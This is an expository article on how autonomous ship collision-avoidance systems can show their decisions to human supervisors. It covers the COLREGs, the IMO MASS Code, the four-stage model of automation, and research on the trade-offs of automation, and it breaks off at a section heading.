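# Stages of information processing as a basis for showing operators how autonomous systems decide: the case of ship collision avoidance

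## Why must a ship's supervisor be able to see how the system decides?

A ship's collision-avoidance system is software that detects other vessels, judges the risk they pose, and plans and carries out a manoeuvre to keep clear of them. In most designs, a human supervisor still monitors the software from the bridge or from an office ashore and can step in. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long found that people do this kind of monitoring poorly. One remedy they propose is transparency, meaning a display that shows what the software is doing, why, and what it will do next. A group led by Koen van de Merwe, of the Norwegian ship-certification company DNV and the University of South-Eastern Norway, chose what to display using a model of automation that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The model splits a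 machine's work into four stages patterned on human thinking.

### How a navigator avoids a collision

On a conventional ship, the officer of the watch does this work by eye and with a few instruments. Radar gives the distance and bearing of anything that returns an echo, and tracking the echo over successive sweeps gives the other vessel's course and speed. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed. The electronic chart (ECDIS) plots the ship's own position against depths, coastline and buoys. These sources can disagree, and part of the navigator's skill is knowing which instrument to doubt. For example, a small wooden boat may return a faint echo and carry no AIS.

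From the other vessel's track the navigator works out two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance that will separate the two vessels if both hold their course and speed. The time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they will take to get there. If **r** is the other vessel's position relative to one's own ship and **v** is its relative velocity, then:

TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

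CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|

For example, a ship is steering north at 12 knots, and another vessel, four nautical miles to the north and four to the east, is steering west at 10 knots. The formulas give a CPA of about half a mile in just under 22 minutes, with the first ship crossing the other's bow. If the first ship immediately turned 40 degrees to starboard (right), the CPA would grow to about 1.7 miles and the other vessel would pass ahead. Both results hold only if no other vessel changes course, so navigators keep recalculating.

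The numbers alone do not settle who should move. For that, navigators turn to the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which date from 1972. For power-driven vessels in sight of one another the main cases are these:

- **Head-on.** Both vessels turn to starboard and pass port side to port side.
- **Crossing.** The vessel that has the other on its own starboard side gives way, and avoids crossing ahead if it can.
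- **Overtaking.** The vessel coming up from behind keeps clear.

In crossing and overtaking, one ship is the give-way vessel and must take early and substantial action. The other is the stand-on vessel and should hold its course and speed, so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be. But the stand-on vessel may act once it is clear that the other is not giving way, and must act when the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. In the example above, the northbound ship has the other vessel to starboard, so it must give way, and turning to starboard is the natural choice.

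Much of collision avoidance calls for judgement because the COLREGs do not set a minimum CPA in miles or say how many minutes count as "early". They also change the duties in fog, when vessels cannot see each other, and give special standing to vessels that cannot manoeuvre freely. Geography can make the decision harder too. In the test encounters that van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues built for *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, the harder cases included an obstacle, such as a buoy, that ruled out manoeuvres otherwise open to the ship.

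### From steering to supervising

Shipowners want software to take over this work mainly to save money, run ships more efficiently and keep crews out of danger. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, cite estimates that human error accounts for 89 to 96 per cent of collisions. Such estimates leave out the far larger number of encounters that crews resolved safely, so they do not show that software would do better.

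Taking the navigator off the bridge does not take people out of the operation. In 2021 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted a scale of four degrees of autonomy:

1. A crewed ship with automated processes and decision support.
2. A remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board.
3. A remotely controlled ship without them.
4. A fully autonomous ship.

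Even at the fourth degree, as Zhang and colleagues point out, people ashore still monitor the ship and serve as a backup.

In remote control, an operator steers the ship in real time from a shore station. In remote supervision, the software steers and the operator intervenes only when necessary. Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of supervisor. A backup operator keeps evaluating the navigational information and decides whether to take over, while a passive operator stands by until the system requests help. The passive role requires less attention, but it works only if the software can detect its own problems, and a vessel it has failed to detect would not trigger a request for help.

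Human-factors research gives the most reason to worry about the backup operator's job, even though it sounds safer. A navigator builds up a picture of the situation by tracking the traffic and choosing a turn. A supervisor may have the same data on a screen but does none of that work, so their picture becomes less detailed or out of date. Supervisors also come to rely more on the software. After it has handled several hundred encounters correctly, checking the next one just as carefully seems like wasted effort, and most people will check less. This is a sensible use of attention on nearly every occasion, so it need not be laziness.

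Mica Endsley, an American engineer, named the resulting problem the automation conundrum. As van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) put it in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, the more reliable and robust automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and to intervene effectively. If software mishandles one encounter in twenty, its supervisor will soon see it fail and will stay alert. If it mishandles one in twenty thousand, the supervisor may never have seen a failure before the first one that matters, and may be badly out of practice at taking over. In the crossing example, a supervisor who noticed the problem after 15 minutes would also have less than seven minutes left to work out the traffic, choose a manoeuvre and let the ship respond. The conundrum is a generalisation from research on many kinds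 of automation, not a measured law for ships, but nothing about a ship's bridge suggests that it would not apply there.

The COLREGs require a stand-on vessel to keep its course and speed. A supervisor who sees the ship holding course towards a crossing vessel therefore cannot tell from its movement, until late in the encounter, whether the software has identified the other vessel and is properly standing on, or has missed it. To tell sooner, the supervisor needs the software to show whether it has detected the vessel, how it has classified the encounter, and what it plans to do if the other ship fails to turn.

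A supervisor could get round this by working out every encounter independently and comparing answers. That would check the system, but it amounts to navigating the ship by hand, and it becomes unworkable if one person is responsible for several ships. In their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues take up the argument that people fall out of the loop less because a machine does the work than because it gives them too little feedback about it. Much of the case for transparency rests on this claim. A better display should fix much of the problem if poor feedback is the main cause, but it may go unread if the cause is that people stop paying attention to work they are not doing.

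### Situation awareness, workload and two meanings of "transparent"

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on, and Endsley's standard definition gives it three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is present, such as a vessel a little under six miles off on the starboard side. Level 2 is understanding what it means, in this case that the vessel is crossing and we must give way. Level 3 is projecting what comes next, here that the two ships will pass half a mile apart in 22 minutes if neither turns. A supervisor needs all three levels for the traffic, as any navigator does, and also for the software, which produces its own assessment of the traffic and its own plan. When the supervisor's assessment differs from the software's, the supervisor has to find out which is wrong.

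Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. It bears on transparency in two opposing ways. Extra information about the software is extra material to read and absorb, which could raise workload just when an encounter becomes urgent. Yet a supervisor who can read off the software's intentions no longer has to infer them from the ship's behaviour, and that could lower it. Van de Merwe and colleagues use the phrase "free lunch" for the hope that transparency might ease the conundrum without giving up the benefits of automation, and suggest that the design of the display may matter as much as the amount of information on it. (The experiments they reviewed lean towards a benefit, though unevenly.)

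"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. In the "seeing-through" sense, a transparent machine is one that its user does not notice. Someone operating a distant robot over a fast link, with good feedback and an immersive display, can feel present where the robot is. In the "seeing-into" sense, the designer makes the machine more noticeable so that the user can follow its workings. Both have a place in a remote centre, the first when an operator steers a ship from shore and the second when an operator supervises software. From here on, transparency means seeing-into.

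A supervisor can see how a system decides only if its reasoning is understandable. Van de Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning of some AI systems can be difficult or even impossible for people to understand, and Zhang and colleagues make the same point about neural networks on ships. A program that calculates the closest point of approach (CPA), looks up a rule and selects a turn produces intermediate results that a display can show, but a network that goes straight from sensor data to a rudder command may not.

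### Ships and rules in late 2026

Few ships yet need a supervisor of this kind. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports that the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships is limited, while a growing number are going through successful trials. The best known are the *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship built for the Norwegian fertiliser company Yara, and the barges of the Norwegian grocery wholesaler ASKO. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) credits the *Zhi Fei* with the first fully autonomous container voyage from end to end. A ship described as "autonomous" may still have a crew aboard while software handles its navigation.

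The industry's expectations have moved in the same direction. Michael Kei is a vice president at ABS, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and certifies them. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations. If that is right, supervision will be a lasting part of shipping rather than a temporary step towards crewless ships, and the quality of the supervisor's display will matter for a long time.

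International rules now assume a supervisor as well. In May 2026 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026. The Code is not binding, and its provisions use "should" throughout. Under IMO's timetable, the committee was to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to plan a period of gathering experience with the Code. A mandatory version is due to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

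The Code places a human master in charge of every ship at all times, though the master may work from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board. Crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions where appropriate, and override it. They should have ample time and enough information to establish situational awareness. IMO defines this in terms close to Endsley's three levels, but adds the condition of the ship's own systems to what a person must perceive. The override for the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. The Code also touches on loss of involvement, saying that companies should design watchkeeping duties so that people stay attentive. In the version of the Code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), applicants for approval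 submit a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to machines, with enough detail for the authorities to evaluate the operators' expected workload and support.

Shani Friedman (2026), a specialist in the law of the sea, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that compulsory human oversight conflicts with defining "autonomous" by the absence of human intervention. Working from a late draft, Friedman also doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist under the Code. The adopted text weakens this objection. It calls equipment autonomous if it can determine its actions without human intervention under specified conditions, and a function can meet that test while somebody watches it. The practical tension is harder to dismiss. The Code expects operators to be always able and prepared to take over from the software without risk to the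 outcome, but according to the automation conundrum, good software makes them less ready to do so.

The Code clearly calls for transparency but gives little detail. Designers should keep the system's operations and decision-making transparent, and software should be explainable for all decision-making processes. Some provisions concern documents and audits, covering data sources, design procedures and how well staff understand the technology in general. Others relate more directly to what the supervisor sees. The navigation system should make the information it obtains, and all its analysis, accessible "as necessary", and operators should get accurate, timely and unambiguous information. IMO leaves designers to decide how much of the analysis is necessary during a crossing encounter and in what order a supervisor should see it. The Code does divide a "control action" into acquiring information,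 analysing it, making a decision and implementing an action, the same four steps that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000.

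## What are the four stages of automation, and what were they meant to decide?

Engineers automating a job have to choose which part to give the machine and how much of it to leave to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a method for making that choice in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They thought the choice needed care because automating a task also changes what people do, and can give them new work in coordinating with the machine.

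Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had helped write a well-known scale of automation in 1978. Parasuraman and Wickens, both psychologists, had helped edit the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report on how far the United States should automate air traffic control. The report contains a three-part forerunner of the four-stage model.

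### From human thinking to types of automation

The model divides the work of a person doing a task unaided into four steps. The first is sensory processing, in which the person turns to the available sources, attends to some of them and registers the raw data. The second involves perception and working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. The person becomes aware of what the data mean, combines them and draws inferences. In the third step, the person makes a decision. The fourth, called response selection, is carrying out an action that fits the decision. In the crossing encounter, the officer sees an echo on the radar, works out that the other vessel will pass too close, decides to turn to starboard, and puts the wheel over.

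A machine can assist with or take over any of these steps, so each has a matching type of automation: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection (decision selection for short), and action implementation.

Automation of information acquisition supports the senses. At a low level it may only move a sensor, as when an air traffic radar sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern. At a moderate level it organises the incoming data, for instance by listing aircraft in order of priority or highlighting one that may be in trouble. Filtering is more complex, because the machine shows the operator some items and withholds others. Parasuraman and colleagues separated filtering from highlighting because highlighting leaves the raw data in view. If a ship's software wrongly dims the echo of a small wooden boat, the officer can still find it on the screen, but not if the software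 removes the echo as clutter.

Information analysis covers memory and inference. A simple form is prediction, such as a cockpit display that extends another aircraft's track into the future. More advanced forms combine several measurements into one. When aircraft are landing on two runways with converging approaches, the converging runway display aid projects the traffic on one approach onto the other, so that controllers don't have to do it in their heads. On a ship, software that calculates CPA and TCPA from another vessel's track belongs at this stage.

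In decision selection, the machine helps to choose among possible actions or makes the choice itself. An expert system does this with rules that prescribe a particular action if certain conditions hold. Decision selection differs from analysis because a choice depends on how much each outcome matters as well as how likely it is. Analysis might predict whether two ships will pass within half a mile, which is a question with a right answer even if nobody knows it yet. Choosing between a 25-degree turn and a 40-degree one also depends on how much delay a wider margin is worth, so the officer and the software could agree completely about the traffic and still prefer different turns.

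When action implementation is automated, a machine carries out the chosen action in place of the operator's hand or voice. The degree of automation can vary. For example, a photocopier's user may sort the pages by hand or let the machine sort, collate and staple them. In air traffic control, a controller who has decided to pass an aircraft to the next sector can press one key to have the machine complete the transfer.

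The four stages were meant as a structure that designers could use, not as a theory of the mind. They were proposed with the acknowledgment that they almost certainly oversimplify what psychologists have learned about human thinking, but similar simple models had already proved useful in human factors. In most tasks the stages overlap in time and depend on one another, and people more often perceive and act in continuous cycles than go once from stimulus to response. For example, an officer who cannot decide on a turn will look at the radar again. The National Research Council had similarly defended its own division as a convenient way to think about processes that interact.

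### Ten levels of automation

The type of automation leaves open how much of the work the machine does. For that, Parasuraman and colleagues turned to the scale that Sheridan had devised with William Verplank. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, in particular the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. They knew that nobody could yet build a machine to do such work alone, so they described a range of arrangements between manual control and full autonomy. In the condensed form that the 2000 paper uses, the levels are:

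1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and acts.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. It cuts the options down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the human only if it decides to.
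10. It decides and acts on its own, ignoring the human.

A tool that warns an air traffic controller of a conflict between two flight paths and proposes one solution works at level 4. If it also carries out the solution unless the controller steps in, it works at level 6.

The condensed list omits much of the original table, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) describe in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The original was three pages long and showed the human's and the computer's functions side by side, with arrows showing how each depended on the other. It built every level from a few elements: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so it was never meant to rate a whole ship or aircraft. At level 6 of the original, the computer informs the human "in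 plenty of time" to stop it, whereas the condensed version restricts that time. Johnson and colleagues, who reject levels as a basis for designing human-machine teams, quote a later remark by Sheridan that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

Other scales have fewer than ten levels. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes a five-level scale that Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995, and reports that some aircraft operators count only three: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight management computer engaged for hours. The National Research Council described its own levels as qualitative and relative, so level 8 does not mean twice as much automation as level 4.

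### One system, four levels

The ten-level list covers choosing and carrying out an action, but not gathering or interpreting data. A ship whose software tracks fifty vessels and calculates every CPA, but leaves the officer to choose the turn, would therefore be at level 1, the same level as a ship with no software.

In 1998 the National Research Council addressed this by adding two scales. The information scale rated a system on six features: filtering data, sending the right data to the right people, transforming data into more useful forms, estimating how certain the data are, checking sensors against one another, and understanding users' requests. A system that did well on all six had the highest level of information automation. The action scale had only two positions, manual and automatic. Parasuraman and colleagues split the information scale into acquisition and analysis. They kept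 the ten levels for decision selection and let the other three stages, including action implementation, vary from low to high.

The result is a profile with four levels of automation, one for each stage. Parasuraman and colleagues illustrated it with two systems, one with fairly high automation of acquisition and little automation of the other stages, and one with high automation of all four. Both systems automate information gathering, but they leave people with very different work.

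Two systems can also share a level on the original scale and still differ. Suppose that two ships each carry software that recommends a single manoeuvre, which is level 4:

| Stage | Ship A | Ship B |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: software finds and tracks all vessels | Low: the officer spots vessels and enters them |
| Information analysis | High: software calculates CPA and TCPA and classifies the encounter | Low: the officer judges the encounter and enters the result |
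| Decision selection | Level 4: software recommends one turn | Level 4: software recommends one turn |
| Action implementation | Low: a helmsman steers the turn by hand | High: the autopilot steers the course that the officer sets |

Suppose the small wooden boat is in the path of each ship. If the software on ship A misses the boat, it will recommend a turn that ignores it, and the officer may never have looked for the boat. On ship B, the recommendation takes account of the boat as long as the officer has seen it. But the officer can also misjudge the encounter, and the software will then recommend a sensible turn for the wrong kind of encounter. Once the turn begins, the person at ship A's wheel will feel it if the ship responds sluggishly, but ship B has nobody at the wheel. Officers on both ships should be wary of the recommendation, but for different reasons, which the label "level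 4" does not show.

The levels of automation at the four stages are not completely independent. A machine that acts without waiting for approval must be able to carry out the action, so a high level of automation in decision selection requires automatic implementation. For this reason, the National Research Council applied its manual-or-automatic scale only where the computer offers options or advice. The ten-level scale also mixes decision selection with implementation, since every level from 5 upwards describes the computer executing something. Below level 5, a designer can set the two stages separately, combining good advice with manual control, or a human choice with automatic execution.

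### How a designer chooses the type and level

The designer first decides which of the four stages need automation, then picks a provisional level for each. Next, the designer uses experiments, models or experience with similar systems to assess how that arrangement would affect the people who work with it. For example, if a low level of automated information analysis helps them, the designer considers a higher one, and continues until a further increase would harm their performance more than help it. This gives a range of acceptable levels, which other considerations then narrow. Because a change at one stage can alter people's work at another, the designer repeats the procedure.

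Parasuraman and colleagues made the effects on people their primary criteria and discussed four of them, the first of which is mental workload. Sorting or summarising information can reduce workload, but a machine that is awkward to set up can add to it when the operator is already busy. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors design standard, warns against automation that adds work when people are busy and removes it when they are not. For instance, an autopilot that pilots can engage during the cruise may relieve them when they already have little to do.

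Situation awareness is the second criterion. People are less likely to notice changes that someone or something else makes than changes they make themselves.

The third criterion is complacency, or trusting a machine so much that people stop checking it. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that this is worst when a person also has other tasks, and when the machine is highly but not perfectly reliable. Attention also drifts during uneventful work in general. Gawron describes a later simulator study in which 18 airline pilots reported that 21 per cent of their thoughts were unrelated to the task when the flight went to plan, compared with 7 per cent when it did not.

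Skill loss is the last of the four and takes the longest to appear. People who never make a certain kind of decision get worse at making it. In another later study that Gawron summarises, researchers tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft, but their cognitive skills had declined, including navigating without the flight computer and recognising failures. The sample was small, but the result fits the idea that a person can lose the skills of one stage and keep those of another. A designer who tested only whether operators can still steer could easily miss such a loss.

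The secondary criteria concern the machine and the consequences of its errors. Reliability comes first, because an unreliable machine is unlikely to reduce workload or improve awareness for long. Engineers often estimate reliability with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. The National Research Council gives the example of a controller's radar, which fails if the antenna, the computers, the displays or the controller's attention fails. If each of the four independently failed once in a thousand occasions, the whole function would fail about four times in a thousand. The computers fail only if both the main one and its backup fail. If each independently failed once in a hundred occasions, they would fail together once in ten thousand.

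The National Research Council urged great caution about such figures. An estimate of 0.997 may have a wide margin of error, and nobody has a good way to measure the reliability of people or software. The diagram also leaves out failures that analysts don't foresee. The Council doubted that any analyst would have predicted that a construction worker with a mechanical digger would cut the power to New York's radar approach control centre. An accident like that could also disable a main computer and its backup together, in which case the figure of one in ten thousand would no longer apply.

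Parasuraman and colleagues discussed one other secondary criterion at length, the harm a wrong decision or action could do. They defined risk as the harm from an error multiplied by its probability. Where the risk is low, a designer can automate the decision almost completely, since an occasional mistake does little harm and automation frees people for other work. Where it is high, the human should normally keep the choice, except in emergencies that leave no time for a human response. For example, a nuclear reactor automatically lowers its control rods and shuts down when it detects certain serious faults. The designers can justify this because they can specify the triggering conditions in advance. Parasuraman and colleagues also listed manufacturing cost, legal liability and ease of integration with other systems as criteria.

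The paper's abstract calls the model an "objective basis" for deciding what to automate, which seems too strong. The model gives designers a fixed set of questions, but they still have to weigh reduced workload against lost skill, and two careful designers could weigh these differently. The paper itself warns against treating the model as a prescription for one type or level of automation. It also left open whether the stages predict how people perform, which later researchers have tested and disputed.

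### The air traffic control example

Parasuraman and colleagues applied the procedure to future air traffic control, drawing on the 1998 report. Airlines wanted more capacity from crowded airspace, and controllers would need help to provide it.

According to the 1998 report, controllers struggle to catch rare and unexpected events, tend to see what they expect to see, have trouble predicting where several aircraft will be and when, and have limited working memory. But they are very good at solving problems when they have accurate information that stays in front of them, and they can outperform machines when a problem calls for creativity or unusual knowledge. The National Research Council wanted designers to compensate for the weaknesses and use the strengths, and it rejected automating something merely because the technology existed. Most of the weaknesses belong to the first two stages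 of the later model, and the main strength belongs to the third.

The 2000 paper makes similar recommendations. It says designers can use high levels of automation to acquire and analyse information if they can show that the system is reliable. For decision selection, they should use high levels only when the risk is low. Otherwise the computer should go no higher than level 4, where it recommends an action but does not carry it out. For example, if an aircraft has to climb through the altitude of another in congested airspace, the software may propose ways of keeping them apart, but it should leave the choice to the controller. If designers still automate a risky decision beyond level 4, they should leave a person some part in executing it, so that the person has another chance to catch a mistake.

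The National Research Council had explained where the line between low and high risk might fall. Handing an aircraft to another controller has predictable consequences, so a machine can decide to do it. An instruction to a pilot can look just as routine on a controller's screen, but its outcome is less certain because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply. The FAA adopted the same limit in its design standard, which advises that automation do no more than suggest an alternative for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Another rule in that standard is harder to reconcile with the four-stage model. It tells designers to automate a well-practised set of actions completely or leave all of it to the user, because automating only part brings no benefit and may make performance worse. A designer who divides a task by stage could automate only part of such a set.

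An autonomous ship is more automated than the 2000 recommendations generally advised. Its software chooses and carries out manoeuvres when a mistake could sink a vessel, which puts it at level 6 or above for a high-risk decision. The emergency exception does not obviously cover it, since a crossing encounter usually leaves a person many minutes to respond. Reliability was only one of the criteria, so a shipowner could not justify the design solely by arguing that software has become far more reliable since 2000.

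### A method for dividing work, not for designing displays

The procedure sets how much of each stage, such as sensing or analysis, the machine will do and how much is left to people. The model treats displays mostly as a form of automation. A cockpit screen that predicts another aircraft's path automates some of the pilot's analysis. It gives information about the other aircraft, but it need not show how the software made the prediction or how far to trust it.

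The ten-level scale comes closer to addressing the supervisor's problem, since levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in when the computer informs the human of what it has done. But these levels specify only whether a message appears after the computer has acted, not what the message must contain. A ship could meet the definition of level 7 by displaying "course altered 40 degrees to starboard". The supervisor would still not know which vessel the software had reacted to, whether it had detected the wooden boat, or what other turns it had considered. The FAA covers this separately from its levels of automation, in a general requirement that a system keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output.

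Parasuraman and colleagues asked how much to automate at each stage. For a ship that detects, analyses, decides and steers by itself, the designer has already chosen a high level at every stage. The profile of levels then has a second use, which the 2000 paper did not develop. Each high level shows where the supervisor has not done the work and cannot reconstruct it from the ship's movements, so a display might have to supply the missing information. Van de Merwe and colleagues used the four stages in this way and renamed them to suit ships.

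## Do the stages predict how well people work with automation?

The 2000 model sorts a machine's work into four stages, but it does not show that people's performance depends on which stages the machine handles. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published the main test of this, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They concluded that people perform better with more automation while it works but worse when it fails, and that this danger grows once the machine starts choosing actions. Other researchers have since challenged both the conclusion and the idea of dividing work into stages.

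### Ranking systems by degree of automation

The experiments covered tasks as different as process control and aviation, so Onnasch and colleagues needed a common scale. They used "degree of automation", which combines stage and level. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree if it works at a higher level within a stage, automates a later stage, or both. For example, software that calculates CPA has a lower degree than software that also recommends a turn, and software that also steers the turn has a higher degree still.

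The scale ranks systems by degree of automation but doesn't measure how far apart they are, and it cannot rank every pair. For example, one of the two ships compared earlier has automated sensing and analysis and a helmsman at the wheel, while the other has manual sensing and an autopilot. Each ship is more automated than the other at some stage, so neither has the higher degree of automation overall. None of the 18 experiments compared systems that differ in this way.

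For each experiment, the team ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed. It gave two conditions different performance ranks only if the original study had found a statistically significant difference between them. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). Suppose people do equally well with the two lower degrees of automation and significantly better with the highest. Performance is then better with more automation in two of the three pairs of conditions and tied in the third, so tau is about 0.82. The team averaged the taus across experiments, counting each study once.

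| Measure | Studies | Average tau | Effect of more automation in the individual studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, no difference in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, not worse in 4 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no difference in 4, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse in 5, no difference in 4, better in 2 |

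"Breakdown" here means that the automation stopped completely after working reliably for a time, and people had to do the task by hand. Wickens and others call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of software that helps surgeons keep their bearings inside a patient's body. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but do more harm when it makes a mistake.

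The benefit for routine performance is the firmest of the four results. The workload result missed the usual threshold for significance, and the situation awareness result only just met it. The original studies rarely reported effect sizes, so the method could not use them. A small experiment that found nothing, perhaps because it had too few participants, counted as much as a large one. The awareness measure combined studies that questioned people directly about the situation with studies where the team inferred poor awareness from mistakes, such as following bad advice from the machine. If a ship's software missed a wooden boat but kept running, a supervisor's failure to notice would fall under this measure, not under performance after a breakdown.

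### The boundary between informing and deciding

These averages don't yet show that stages matter. Degree of automation rises with either a higher level or a later stage, so differences in level alone could have produced the whole pattern. To examine the effect of stages, Onnasch and colleagues selected six experiments comparing automation that only informs people (the first two stages) with automation that also helps to choose an action (the third). In these six, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, compared with +0.51 and −0.34 across all the studies.

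Onnasch and colleagues explained this with the generation effect, which is that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. An officer whose software reports that a crossing vessel will pass within half a mile still has to choose a turn, and so has to check the other traffic and the depth of water. If the software chooses the turn, the officer may never check either, and so may know less about the situation if the software stops. They therefore advised designers who worry about breakdowns to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They rejected the advice that a medium amount of automation is best, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

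A tau of −0.90 makes the evidence for the boundary look much stronger than it is. The team looked for the boundary after seeing the overall results, so the pattern is more likely to be due to chance. Only two of the six experiments had a result for performance after a breakdown, and Manzey and Onnasch had worked on both. Crossing the boundary also usually means adding automation, because a machine that recommends a turn normally analyses the traffic as well. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of a later stage from the effect of more automation in general.

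Even if the boundary is real, it divides the work into two parts, not four. A presentation hosted by NASA simplifies the model to two such parts, "situation assessment" and "decision and action". The six experiments give no reason to think that automated sensing and automated analysis affect people differently, although the four-stage model treats them as separate stages.

### Do professionals show the same trade-off?

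Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, have studied automation in nuclear control rooms for about twenty years. In their 2018 paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone but students. One of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, a study of airline pilots, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Four studies could hardly have shown whether expertise changes the trade-off, although Onnasch and colleagues had reported that it did not. The four are also weak evidence against the trade-off, since one had six participants and another had three in each condition.

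Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a more direct test with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Eight crews tested the plant's pressure relief valves using software that guided them through the procedure. Each crew worked once without automation and once at each of three increasing degrees of it. In every scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice this and shut a second valve to block the flow. The degree of automation did not significantly affect the crews' workload or how well they dealt with the stuck valve. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

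Wickens, Onnasch, Angelina Sebok and Manzey replied that this was not a proper test. Their strongest objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, which is the benefit side of the trade-off, and so could not show that the trade-off is absent. They also doubted that eight crews were enough to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance.

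The two sides also disagree about what counts as a failure. Wickens and colleagues objected that the valve had failed, not the software guiding the crew, and that better guidance might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve. But the software could not go on to its next step while the valve was open, so the crew did lose some of the software's help. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation events to argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly. Their argument also applies well to ships, because collision-avoidance software can work exactly as designed and still choose a dangerous turn if a radar or AIS receiver gives it bad data. The supervisor has to cope with the dangerous turn whether the fault is in the software or the sensor.

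The evidence for the surprising rise in situation awareness comes from an unusual questionnaire. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. In slides titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) defended the questionnaire, arguing that it had detected differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment. These results show that the questionnaire measures something, but not necessarily awareness of a changing situation. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems and poorer cooperation with the software as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues wanted to give these reports more weight, and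 the reports are at least a reason not to be reassured by the absence of a performance effect.

Other studies in realistic settings are inconclusive. The same slides describe a 2002 experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming awareness or performance after a failure. But the participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the software. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe) reports that perceived workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal operation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on workload in car driving as mixed.

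An exploratory nuclear study from 2009 comes closer to a ship supervisor's job. The automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning found 17 probable cases of operators falling out of the loop, but concluded after experts had examined these cases that the expected decline in performance was absent. The study did not compare high automation with low, so it could not show how the operators would have performed with less automation.

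Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they regard the question as open, which seems right. The trade-off is fairly well supported for tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but the evidence from professionals is too sparse to confirm it or rule it out. The supervisor of an autonomous ship is a trained professional, like the nuclear operators, but may have nothing to do for hours, whereas a crew using procedure software still works through the procedure.

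### Interdependence, loops and shortcuts

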